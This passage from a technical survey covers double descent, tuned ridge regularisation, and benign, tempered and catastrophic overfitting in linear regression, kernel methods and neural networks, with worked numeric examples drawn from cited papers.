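Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with the best ridge penalty, an additional training example never raises the expected test error. Unlike the formulas above, their theorem needs no limit of large n and d. It holds for every true weight vector, every noise level and every number of weights and examples, under these assumptions:

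- The inputs are Gaussian, with uncorrelated features of equal variance.
- The expected label is a linear function of the input, and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance.
- The penalty is the best one for the given number of examples, on average over training sets.

The proof builds on the calculation above. With the best penalty, each direction contributes σ²/(ns + dσ²/r²) to the test error, where ns is an eigenvalue of XᵀX. A new example adds a matrix to XᵀX that can raise its eigenvalues but never lower them, and dσ²/r² does not depend on n, so each contribution falls or stays the same. Test error also never rises with more data when the penalty is larger than the best one.

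A companion theorem covers model size, for inputs with a fixed number of features and a model that uses only their projection onto d random directions. With the best penalty for each d, increasing d never raises the average test error.

That second guarantee depends on the random directions, each of which carries an equal share of the signal. In the example from Hastie and colleagues where a share (1 + γ)⁻² of the signal is missing, later features carry less than earlier ones. Tuned ridge then has an excess risk of 4.02 at γ = 0.22, 3.24 at γ = 1 and 3.80 at γ = 2.8. The peak is gone, but the best model size is now close to the threshold, where the unpenalised fit does worst.

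*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that, with an optimally tuned penalty, more data also does not raise the test error for correlated features in the limit of large n and d. This holds even when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. The paper also shows that tuning is necessary, because for any fixed positive penalty there are noise levels at which more data raises the error, even with equal-variance features.

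For some distributions, test error can rise with more data even when the ridge penalty is tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example with two features. With probability 0.98, only the first feature is active and the label is 1. Otherwise, only the second is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best possible predictor has a test error of 8. Tuned ridge exceeds this by less than 0.157 with one training example and by more than 0.179 with two. The noise is confined to one feature, so a single penalty is either too weak for that feature or too strong for the clean one.

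### The peak in networks

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested tuned penalties where their theorems do not apply. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, they fitted linear models whose features were the outputs of a random, untrained network layer. They first varied the number of examples while using 500 features, then varied the number of features while using 500 examples. In both experiments, test error peaked for models with little or no penalty but not for those with the best penalty.

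They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Each network was trained for a million steps, without added label noise. Test error peaked at intermediate widths when weight decay was absent or too weak. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks got wider. No single value was best for all widths, so removing the peak this way requires tuning weight decay separately for each width.

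Label noise raises the peak in deep networks, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with completely random labels. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 0.1 for every class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.303. At a width near the threshold, networks trained by ordinary SGD fitted the random labels and were confidently wrong on new ones, with an average test loss of 8.659.

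For comparison, Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of many networks sampled with a noisy version of SGD, under a Gaussian prior that favours small weights. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303 at the same width, with no peak. This is consistent with variance explaining the peak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty, because they changed the prior and the averaging together. They also averaged ordinary SGD networks without the prior. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak. With completely random labels, the loss still rose when they averaged 16 networks.

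These experiments do not provide a theory of the peak in trained networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that the peak is rigorously understood in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods, but that a complete theory is still missing.

### How much of the damage comes from fitting exactly

Test error is almost as high just before the point where exact fits first become possible, so the peak at that point doesn't prove that exact fitting is harmful. At γ = 0.9, the model has too few weights to fit the labels exactly, and its average squared residual is still a tenth of the noise variance, but its excess risk is 9, compared with 1.59 for tuned ridge.

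Leaving the penalty at zero increases the risk by the difference between the table's two risk columns, which is 0.26 at γ = 0.5, 7.41 at γ = 0.9, 8.47 at γ = 1.1, 0.39 at γ = 2 and 0.06 at γ = 5. The last three fits are all exact, yet the increase varies among them by a factor of more than 100. An untuned penalty near the threshold, where the data are nearly singular on both sides, therefore causes much of the damage that people blame on exact fitting.

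Far beyond the threshold, the exact fit predicts poorly, and a penalty improves it very little. At γ = 5, even tuned ridge has an excess risk of 4.19, barely better than predicting zero, because one example for every five weights gives too little information about the signal. When the features have equal variance and the amounts of signal and noise are fixed, an exact fit can't avoid this problem. Its variance, σ²/(γ − 1), is small only when γ is large, and the model then misses nearly all of the signal. To absorb noise harmlessly and still learn the signal, an exact fit needs features with very unequal variances, which effective ranks measure.

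## When fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm

A model that fits noisy labels exactly can still predict well when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very weakly in a great many others. If the signal lies in the strong directions, the minimum-norm solution uses those directions to fit the signal and the weak ones to fit most of the noise. The weak directions barely affect predictions at new inputs.

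Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of an exact fit to noisy labels goes to zero as the training set grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out what variances this requires. The next section covers the other two outcomes, in which the excess risk settles at a positive constant or diverges.

### Five strong directions and 100,000 weak ones

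Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with 100,005 independent Gaussian features. Five strong features have variance 1, and the other 100,000, the tail, have variance 0.0001 each. Each label is a linear function of the strong features plus zero-mean noise with variance σ².

The tail part of an input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. For two different inputs, the inner product of the tail parts averages zero and has a mean square of 100,000 × 0.0001² = 0.001, so its typical size is about 0.03. The tail parts of the training inputs are therefore almost perpendicular to one another, and the matrix of their inner products is close to 10 times the identity.

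Let Z be the matrix of strong features, with 100 rows and five columns. Then XXᵀ is approximately ZZᵀ + 10I, and the formula ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the weights on the strong features as

Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + 10I)⁻¹y.

This is the ridge solution for the five strong features alone, with nλ = 10 and hence λ = 0.1. The training objective has no penalty, but the tail acts as a ridge penalty with λ equal to the sum of the tail variances divided by n. The irrelevant features held back the strong feature in the same way in the earlier comparison of gradient descent with one-pass SGD.

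The tail weights fit the residual e_j that this ridge solution leaves on each training example j. They are approximately the sum of the training inputs' tail parts, each multiplied by e_j/10. At training input j, they add (e_j/10) × 10 = e_j to the prediction, which completes the exact fit. A new input's tail part has an inner product of about 0.03 with each of the training ones, so each residual adds about 0.3% of its size to the new prediction, with a random sign. Over 100 examples, the combined variance of these additions is about 100 × (σ²/10²) × 0.001 = 0.001σ². The tail therefore produces something like the narrow spikes of the six-point example. Gradient descent from zero finds this solution by itself.

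The noise also disturbs the five strong weights. Least squares with five weights and 100 examples has a variance of about 5σ²/100 = 0.05σ², which the built-in penalty lowers to about 0.04σ². In total, the noise adds about 0.04σ² to the error.

With 200 equal-variance features and the same 100 examples (γ = 2), the noise adds σ² to the error. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) point out in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* that every exact fit to such features has an error of at least σ²n/(d − n). This bound equals σ² here, so no other exact fit could reduce the error due to noise.

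### Effective ranks and the theorem

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions. Bartlett and colleagues describe the directions after the first k by two effective ranks:

r_k = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

R_k = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If m directions remain and their variances are equal, both ranks equal m. If the variances differ, r_k depends heavily on the largest variance, while R_k measures how widely the variance is spread. In the example, raising a single tail variance from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts r_5 from 100,000 to about 1,000, but R_5 only to about 91,000.

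The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. This means the tail variances must sum to at least b times nvₖ₊₁. With n examples, the tail direction with the largest variance gives XXᵀ an eigenvalue of about nvₖ₊₁, so the condition ensures that no tail direction's eigenvalue exceeds the built-in penalty. In the example, the ranks r_0 to r_4 fall from 15 to 11 and r_5 is 100,000, so k* = 5 for any b up to 1,000.

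The theorem covers two cases. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the noise adds an amount of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the excess risk. Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form that holds with high probability, and a matching lower bound on the expected excess risk. If k* is above that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed share of σ².

The two terms correspond to the two kinds of direction. Noise adds about σ²/n to the error in each direction that stands out, as in ordinary least squares, and there are k* of these. In a tail direction with variance v, it adds only about (σ²/n) × (nv/tail sum)², and summing over the tail gives σ²n/R_k*. For the example, the formula gives 5/100 + 100/100,000 = 0.051, compared with the 0.04 calculated directly. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows when the error from the noise vanishes but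 not exactly how large it is.

R_k* can't exceed the number of tail directions, so the second term is small only if there are far more features than examples. If the tail has only a moderate multiple of n directions, their variances must be nearly equal, but in a much longer tail they can differ more.

### What happens to the signal

The noise term does not involve the true weights, so low excess risk also requires a separate condition on the signal. In the example, the built-in penalty of 0.1 shrinks the strong weights by about 9%, which loses about 1% of the signal variance. With a signal variance of 5 and σ² = 1, as in the earlier table, the total excess risk is about 0.09, compared with 3.5 for the exact fit to 200 equal-variance features.

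For the signal, Bartlett and colleagues require r_0/n to be small, which means the total variance must be small compared with n times the largest variance. When r_0 is below n and n is large, their bound on the signal's contribution is of order ‖w*‖²v₁√(r_0/n), where w* is the vector of true weights. In the example, this expression equals 1.9, far more than the actual loss of about 0.05.

*Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gives a much sharper bound with two parts. The first is all the signal variance in the tail. The second is (tail sum/n)² times the sum of wᵢ²/vᵢ over the leading directions, where wᵢ is the true weight in direction i. For the example, this gives 0 + 0.1² × 5 = 0.05.

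If the label depended on the weak features in the tail instead, the fit would recover only about 0.1% of the signal. The rest would act as additional noise when fitting the strong weights. The original noise would still add exactly as much to the excess risk as before, so the total would be slightly higher than for predicting zero.

| Features, with 100 examples | Location of the signal | Cost of the noise | Signal variance lost |
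|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strong, 100,000 weak | Strong features | 0.04σ² | about 1% |
| 5 strong, 100,000 weak | Weak features | 0.04σ² | all |
| 200 of equal variance | Anywhere | σ² | 50% |
| 100,000 of equal variance | Anywhere | 0.001σ² | 99.9% |

In *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, Lecué and Shang (2023) split the minimum-norm solution into a ridge estimator on the leading directions and an overfitting part on the tail. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for benign overfitting that involve both the covariance and the true weights, so the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether an exact fit will predict well.

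In these bounds, an explicit ridge penalty adds to the tail sum. Setting λ = 0.01 in the example would raise the total penalty from 0.1 to 0.11 and change very little. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that, when the tail is strong enough, any positive penalty smaller than the tail sum changes their bounds by at most a constant factor. A negative penalty cancels part of the tail's built-in penalty, which sometimes helps.

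### How slowly the variances must fall

The tail must be long and even enough to absorb the noise, but its total variance must be small compared with n, or the built-in penalty will shrink the signal too much.

If the covariance is fixed and the inputs have infinitely many dimensions, very few rates of decay satisfy both conditions. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances of the form

vₖ = 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)),

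and prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. With α = 2 and β = 0, for example, the variances after direction k sum to about 1/k and the next one is about 1/k², so r_k is roughly k. It reaches bn only when k is about bn, and the noise then costs at least a fixed share of σ². Any other α above 1 fails for the same reason. If α is below 1, or if α = 1 and β is at most 1, the total variance is infinite.

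Even when overfitting is benign, improvement can be extremely slow. With α = 1 and β = 2, r_k is about k ln k, so k* is about bn/ln n. Both noise terms then shrink like 1/ln n, so halving them requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million.

Overfitting is benign for many more covariances if the dimension p is finite and grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that decay exponentially and add a small constant ε in each of the p directions, as independent measurement noise in every feature would. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p/n goes to infinity and pε/n goes to zero, but not exponentially fast in n. If ε were exponentially small, the decaying part of the variance would exceed ε in a number of directions comparable to n. They regard a very high but finite dimension, with variances that are constant or fall slowly, as the typical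 setting for benign overfitting.

In these examples, the features change as the training set grows. When the set of features is fixed and finite, collecting more data can make a harmless exact fit harmful. With the 100,005 features above, the noise term is 5/n + n/100,000, which falls to a minimum of about 0.014 near 700 examples and then rises to about 0.1 at 10,000. With still more examples, the model approaches the interpolation threshold, where the noise adds the most error.

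### Exact fits that minimise other norms

The Euclidean norm does poorly with equal-variance features, but another norm may do better if the truth has a suitable structure. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and minimising it favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Wang and colleagues study the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm for independent Gaussian features of equal variance, when only a few true weights are non-zero. They prove that its excess risk is close to

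σ²/log(d/n)

when d is much larger than n but not exponentially large. This goes to zero, which refuted a conjecture that Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, trace to Chinot and colleagues. Kur and Pathak recover the same rate by a geometric argument, also for Gaussian features.

The error falls very slowly as the number of features grows. With 400 examples and 20,000 features, the formula gives 0.26σ², in line with the simulations of Wang and colleagues, and halving it would take a million features. If the true model has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1, and σ² = 1, the Euclidean minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of about 1.00, of which 0.98 comes from missed signal and 0.02 from noise. The ℓ1 solution recovers the relevant feature, but its error from noise is about twelve times as large because it spreads the noise over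 at most 400 non-zero weights.

The lasso, which uses an ℓ1 penalty and does not fit the data exactly, does much better. Wang and colleagues note that it achieves the best possible rate, which for one relevant feature is of order σ² log(d)/n, or about 0.025σ² here, ignoring constants. The exact fit's error vanishes in the limit, but at this size it is roughly ten times larger than the lasso's.

Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 can combine the advantages of both. The ℓp norm raises the absolute weights to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, review earlier results for p slightly above 1. With d = n² and one relevant feature, the excess risk falls almost as fast as σ²/n, compared with σ²/log n for the ℓ1 norm. These rates come from *Fast Rates for Noisy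 Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022), whose proofs rely on Gaussian features.

Two papers from autumn 2026 remove the Gaussian assumption for p above 1. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, assume independent, light-tailed features. Suppose that the signal lies in a fixed number of strong features and that there are m tail features of variance s². Ignoring logarithms, overfitting is benign if

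s²m^(2/q) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q, 1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, this requires the tail sum to be much smaller than n and the number of tail features to be much larger than n, as before. As p approaches 1, the second inequality becomes very hard to satisfy. At p = 1.1, m must be much larger than n^5.5, which is 10¹¹ for 100 examples. At p = ∞, where the norm is the largest absolute weight, the first inequality is the hard one to satisfy. The example with 100,000 weak features misses it by a factor of 10,000, because the norm is no larger when all the tail features have a given weight than when only one does, so the tail takes over fitting the signal. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

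Adamczak and colleagues obtain similar conditions for every finite p above 1 and allow heavier tails. For p between 1 and 2, the noise needs only a finite fourth moment and the features slightly more than 2q finite moments. At p = 2, their conditions match the known necessary and sufficient ones.

For p = 1, the Gaussian assumption is essential. Barzilai and Shamir construct a problem in which the features are independent and take only the values ±1 or ±s, and all the true weights are zero. With probability at least 1/5, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm has an excess risk of at least σ² log(n)/9, a bound that grows with the training set size n. For Gaussian features with the same covariance and dimension, results in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) imply that overfitting is benign.

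The difference comes from the ℓ1 norm of the tail weights needed to fit the residuals. With enough ±s features, every pattern of signs over the training examples appears in some feature. The smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the residuals is then the largest residual divided by s, so the choice of strong weight mainly minimises the largest residual and depends on the most extreme noise. With Gaussian features, the norm is proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals, which is also what least squares minimises.

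However, the counterexample needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, or about 10³² for 100 examples. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with ±1 features at realistic dimensions, the error closely followed σ²/log(d/n). The counterexample rules out a general theorem for the ℓ1 norm, but it doesn't imply failure on ordinary datasets.

### Which assumptions matter

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues makes these assumptions:

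- Inputs and labels have mean zero, and an exact fit is always possible.
- After a linear change of coordinates, the features are independent and have light tails.
- The expected label is a linear function of the input.
- The noise has light tails, and its variance is at least σ² at every input.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues note that it fails even for the linear models that approximate very wide neural networks, so their theorem does not apply directly to those models. Tsigler and Bartlett prove their upper bounds without assuming independence. Their bounds require light-tailed inputs and a well-conditioned matrix of inner products between the inputs' tail parts, so no training input may have an unusually short tail part. These bounds cover many kernel methods, which are linear regressions on transformed inputs.

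The data can also have heavy tails. Lecué and Shang obtain the same rate as for Gaussian data when the noise has slightly more than four finite moments and the features have about log n finite moments.

The linear truth is harder to give up. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, studies inputs with a few arbitrary leading features and a tail whose parts are nearly perpendicular between examples, but may differ in length. If example i has a tail part of length ℓᵢ, fitting a residual eᵢ with it takes tail weights of squared length eᵢ²/ℓᵢ². The minimum-norm solution therefore minimises

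‖w_strong‖² + Σ eᵢ²/ℓᵢ²,

where w_strong holds the weights on the leading features and eᵢ is the residual they leave on example i. If every ℓᵢ² equals 10, this is the ridge problem from before. Otherwise it is a weighted least-squares problem in which examples with short tail parts count for more. The weighting does no lasting harm if the truth is linear, because the same weights are then best for every example. If the truth is curved, different weightings have different solutions, and the exact fit generally converges to the wrong one.

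In Shamir's example, the leading feature x is uniform on an interval around zero, the label is eˣ, and the squared length of the tail part is also about eˣ. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best linear predictor gives x a weight of 1.10. The exact fit's weight on x tends to zero, so the fit does no better than predicting zero everywhere. Its excess risk over the best linear predictor stays at 0.41 no matter how much data there is, even though the covariance satisfies the usual conditions for benign overfitting.

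Shamir concludes that benign overfitting should not be expected in linear regression generally, since real data rarely follow a linear model exactly. That conclusion depends on the lengths of the tail parts as well as on the true relationship being curved. If the tail is independent of everything else and all its parts have nearly the same length, the weights are equal and the exact fit converges to the best linear predictor even when the true relationship is curved. Convergence fails when the length of the tail part varies with the leading features or the label. This could plausibly happen in real data, for example if some inputs are noisier or larger overall than others.

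### One exact fit for many learning problems

Shamir's second argument applies even when the truth is linear. The squared error, the absolute error and many other losses are zero when the prediction equals the label and positive otherwise. An exact fit makes all of these losses zero on the training data, so they share the same minimum-norm solution. On new data, however, different losses generally have different best predictors, and a single solution cannot converge to all of them. If overfitting is benign for one loss, it is therefore not benign for any loss with a different best predictor.

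Suppose the label is 1 plus zero-mean noise, which makes it 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The mean label is then 1 and the median is 0. With one constant feature and a suitable tail, the exact fit's predictions tend to 1, which is the best prediction for squared error. The best prediction for absolute error is 0, with an expected error of 1.0, while predicting 1 has an expected error of 1.8. More data will not close this gap, and neither will training on the absolute error, because that leads to the same fit. A model with only the constant feature can't fit every label, so training it on the absolute error would give a prediction near the median.

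The same problem arises when the model passes its linear score through a non-linear function, as a single artificial neuron does. For example, one such function leaves positive scores unchanged and halves negative ones. If the labels are pure noise, +1 or −1 with equal probability, the scores must be 1 and −2 to match them, which average −0.5. At new inputs, the score therefore tends to −0.5 and the prediction to −0.25, although the best prediction for squared error is 0. Shamir proves that every non-linear function of this kind has some zero-mean noise distribution that causes such a bias.

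Whether an exact fit is harmless therefore depends partly on how we measure error on new data. The theorems in this section that show little harm all concern squared error when the true relationship is linear. Errors in the score matter less in classification, because only its sign has to be right.

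## When fitting noisy labels exactly keeps costing accuracy

Some methods that fit noisy labels exactly remain less accurate because of the noise, however much training data they have. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the closest training input. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1 and noise flips each training label with probability p. As the training set grows, the closest training input gets so near to the input being classified that both almost always have the same correct label. The prediction is still wrong with probability p, because it copies a single noisy label.

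The prediction differs from a fresh noisy label when noise has flipped exactly one of the two labels, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.2, the error tends to 0.32. The best possible predictor has an error of 0.20, so the excess risk tends to 0.12, or p(1 − 2p) in general. Cover and Hart proved this limit in 1967.

Taking a majority vote among several neighbours reduces the excess risk, but the classifier no longer fits the training labels exactly. With p = 0.2, the vote is wrong about 10% of the time with three neighbours and 1.2% with eleven. The excess risk disappears only if the number of neighbours keeps growing with the size of the training set.

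### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as the number of examples grows:

| Type | Regression | Classification with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible error | The lowest possible error |
| Tempered | A higher but finite error | An error between the lowest possible and 1 − 1/K |
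| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, as with random guessing |

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. Joining the points with straight segments, as in the six-point example, is also tempered, because the noise variance of the prediction averages 2σ²/3 over each segment, regardless of its length. Mallinar and colleagues give the polynomial through every point as an example of catastrophic overfitting.

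The studies in this section keep the input dimension fixed as the training set grows. Most of the benign examples in the previous section add features as the data grow, which is one reason the two lines of research reach such different conclusions.

### The price in kernel regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on transformed inputs, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the kernel are the variances of the transformed features. Mallinar and colleagues find three cases:

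- With a fixed positive penalty δ on top of the summed squared residuals, the test error tends to σ², so the fit is benign. The same holds without a penalty for the very slow decay that Bartlett and colleagues identified, 1/(i logᵃ i) with a > 1.
- Without a penalty, if λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, the test error tends to ασ².
- Without a penalty, if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−log i), the test error diverges.

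The second case puts an exact price on a faster decay, an excess risk of (α − 1)σ².

In the approximation behind this result, the fit captures a share Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the signal in direction i, where κ is set so that the shares add up to n. For large n, the test error is σ² · n/(n − ΣLᵢ²). If the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent α, replacing the sums with integrals and integrating by parts gives ΣLᵢ² = (1 − 1/α)n, so the test error is ασ². The fit captures a little of very many directions when α is close to 1, but when α is large it captures about n directions almost completely and almost none of the rest, much as it would at the interpolation threshold.

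For inputs in d dimensions, α = 1 + 1/d for the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between two inputs. α has the same value for the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks, which describes how extremely wide networks train when each unit outputs the larger of its input and zero. The predicted excess risk for both kernels is therefore σ²/d, or 0.1σ² in ten dimensions. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, so overfitting with it is catastrophic. Simulations by Mallinar and colleagues on labels of pure noise agree with these categories.

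The formula is not rigorous, because it treats the transformed features as if they were independent Gaussian variables. We can check it in one dimension with the Laplace kernel, whose exact fit approaches straight segments between neighbouring data points as the data become dense. The true excess risk is therefore 2σ²/3, while the formula predicts σ², which is in the right category but 50% too high.

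### Ordinary networks look tempered

Mallinar and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the network fitted every label, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the error levelled off above the lowest possible value. The pattern was the same when the network sorted images into all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

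A much easier task gave a similar result. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was always +1, but a three-layer network that fitted the noisy labels did not learn to output +1 everywhere. Its error against the correct labels was almost proportional to the noise level, as with the nearest-neighbour rule.

In a regression version, a network's test error was nearly the best possible early in training, but began to rise once its training error had fallen below the noise level. ResNets trained on pictures of the digits 0 and 1 also came close to zero error as the amount of data grew, despite the flipped labels, when training was stopped early.

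These experiments used datasets of moderate size, so the limits are extrapolations. The experiments are still good evidence that fitting noise makes ordinary networks less accurate in the settings tested.

### What a model stores and what it expresses

All exact fits to the same noisy labels retain the same noise. Nikolaou defines a trained model's storage as the information it holds about its training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. In his example, an exact fit to 4,096 examples stores about 2,437 bits of label noise, regardless of the learner used. Storage therefore cannot explain why some exact fits predict better than others.

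The other quantity, expressed information, is the entropy of a learner's predictions at one new input when we retrain the learner many times on fresh samples. With two classes, it is 0 bits if the prediction is always the same and 1 bit if each class comes up half the time.

If the most frequent prediction is the best one, the excess risk at that input is the probability of making a different prediction times the resulting increase in expected loss. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the probability is p and the increase is 1 − 2p, so the excess risk is again p(1 − 2p).

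The example has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features. The five learners differ greatly:

| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table that smooths elsewhere | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees added in sequence) | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
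| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The look-up table in this thought experiment returns the stored label, right or wrong, for any input in the training set. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new inputs match a stored one. Each vote includes about 500 examples, so a few wrong labels almost never change the outcome.

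Like the spiked line in the six-point example, the table shows that a predictor can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. Replacing any good predictor's outputs at the training inputs with the training labels gives an exact fit, and hardly changes its accuracy as long as new inputs rarely coincide with the training inputs.

Nikolaou designed the table for this problem and built in which feature mattered, so its result leaves open whether ordinary learners do anything similar. The table also keeps its stored labels apart from the rule it uses for prediction, whereas a network uses one set of weights for both. The random forest is better evidence about practice because it was neither designed for this problem nor given the relevant feature. Its excess risk was about a twenty-sixth of that of a single full-depth tree, because averaging many trees smooths out most of the noise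 each one has memorised.

### Why smoothness is not enough

The look-up table can return a wrong label at a training input and still follow the vote at every other point, however close. A smooth function needs some distance to change from the wrong label back to the true value, so in a fixed dimension the loss of accuracy can persist however much training data is added.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove this for a large family of smooth exact fits. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order k, using the integral of their q-th powers. The theorem covers every exact fit whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, when the inputs have d dimensions and

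d/q < k < 1.5d/q.

With high probability, once n is large enough, the excess risk of all these fits is at least

C · γ^(−qd/(kq − d)),

where C > 0 does not depend on n. In three dimensions with k = q = 2, the exponent is −6. Doubling the allowed norm therefore divides the guaranteed damage by 64, but the guarantee remains positive however much data there is. The theorem assumes noise at every input, light-tailed labels, a smooth best predictor and an input density bounded above and below.

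In outline, the proof shows that each noisy point spoils a neighbourhood:

1. The typical distance between neighbouring training inputs is about n^(−1/d). Placing a separate smooth bump on each input, as high as its label, gives an exact fit whose norm raised to the power q is about n^(kq/d). The smallest possible norm can't be larger than this.
2. A fixed fraction of the training points have clearly wrong labels and lie at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour.
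3. The limit on the total norm leaves most of these points with too little for a sharp spike. The prediction must stay close to the wrong label within a radius of about n^(−1/d).
4. Each spoiled neighbourhood has a volume of about 1/n. There are about n of them, so together they take up a constant share of the input space.

More data makes each neighbourhood smaller but increases the number of neighbourhoods, and the two effects cancel. The condition k > d/q makes the functions continuous, so their values at single points are well defined. The upper limit on k is used in step 1, because without it pairs of very close inputs could make the norm too large.

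The harm occurs even when the model does not fit the noisy labels exactly. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for kernels when q = 2, which applies once the training error is a fixed fraction below σ². The result therefore also covers gradient descent stopped too late and ridge penalties that are too weak. They also prove that overfitting is not benign for the kernels of fully connected ReLU networks in a fixed dimension, which supports the less rigorous argument of Mallinar and colleagues.

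### Spikes on purpose

The way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to let the norm grow much faster, as with the narrow spikes in the six-point example. Haas and colleagues add ρ times a very narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one, which makes the minimum-norm solution behave like this in any dimension.

The narrow kernel has the same effect as the 100,000 weak features in the previous section, even when the dimension is as low as one. The training inputs are far enough apart that the narrow kernel is nearly zero between any two of them, so its matrix on the training set is almost the identity. Adding it to the smooth kernel therefore acts like a ridge penalty of ρ, and its spikes make the fit exact.

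The spikes must be narrower than the gap between the closest two training inputs, which is about n^(−2/d), and ρ must shrink slowly as n grows. With a suitable ρ, the excess risk falls at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n. Haas and colleagues conclude that, given the right kernel, overfitting is neither helpful nor harmful in itself. However, choosing ρ is still as hard as tuning the ridge penalty it imitates.

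They also adapted the idea to networks by adding a tiny wave to the ReLU function, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 radians per unit of input. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary network's test error rose as it fitted the noise, while the modified network fitted every label and its test error stayed close to the best possible. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well. Nobody yet knows how to design such functions for larger architectures.

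### Dimension in ReLU networks

High-dimensional inputs can make special spikes unnecessary. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies two-layer networks on a task where the correct label is always +1 and noise flips a fraction p of the labels. It measures error against the correct labels.

With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered. If training ends at a local minimum of the weight norm among networks that fit every label with a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the error is between two constant multiples of p. This is because, when a flipped example lies between two correctly labelled ones, the score must rise in a straight line from −1 at the flipped example to +1 at the next, so the network misclassifies half of that gap.

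In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the network can fit each flipped label without affecting many other inputs. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero if the dimension is at least about m² for m examples, ignoring logarithms. The proof also requires p to be below some constant and the weights to be close to the smallest possible. It depends on biases, which are constant terms inside the hidden units that push the score towards +1 everywhere. Without biases, a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

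For 500 examples, m² is 250,000 dimensions, but the experiments suggest that far fewer are enough for benign overfitting. With both 500 and 2,000 examples, the results shifted gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension grew, though the error remained well above zero when p was close to 0.5. The results were almost the same with 50 hidden units as with 3,000.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study whether the damage stays limited without the optimiser's influence, by drawing a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the data. If a much smaller network can represent the true function, and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the labels, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most of order Wε, where W is the width and the depth grows with the data. This is a tempered guarantee, but a weak one. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of 100 and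 1% corrupted labels give a bound of 1, which is true of any probability.

### Robustness costs without label noise

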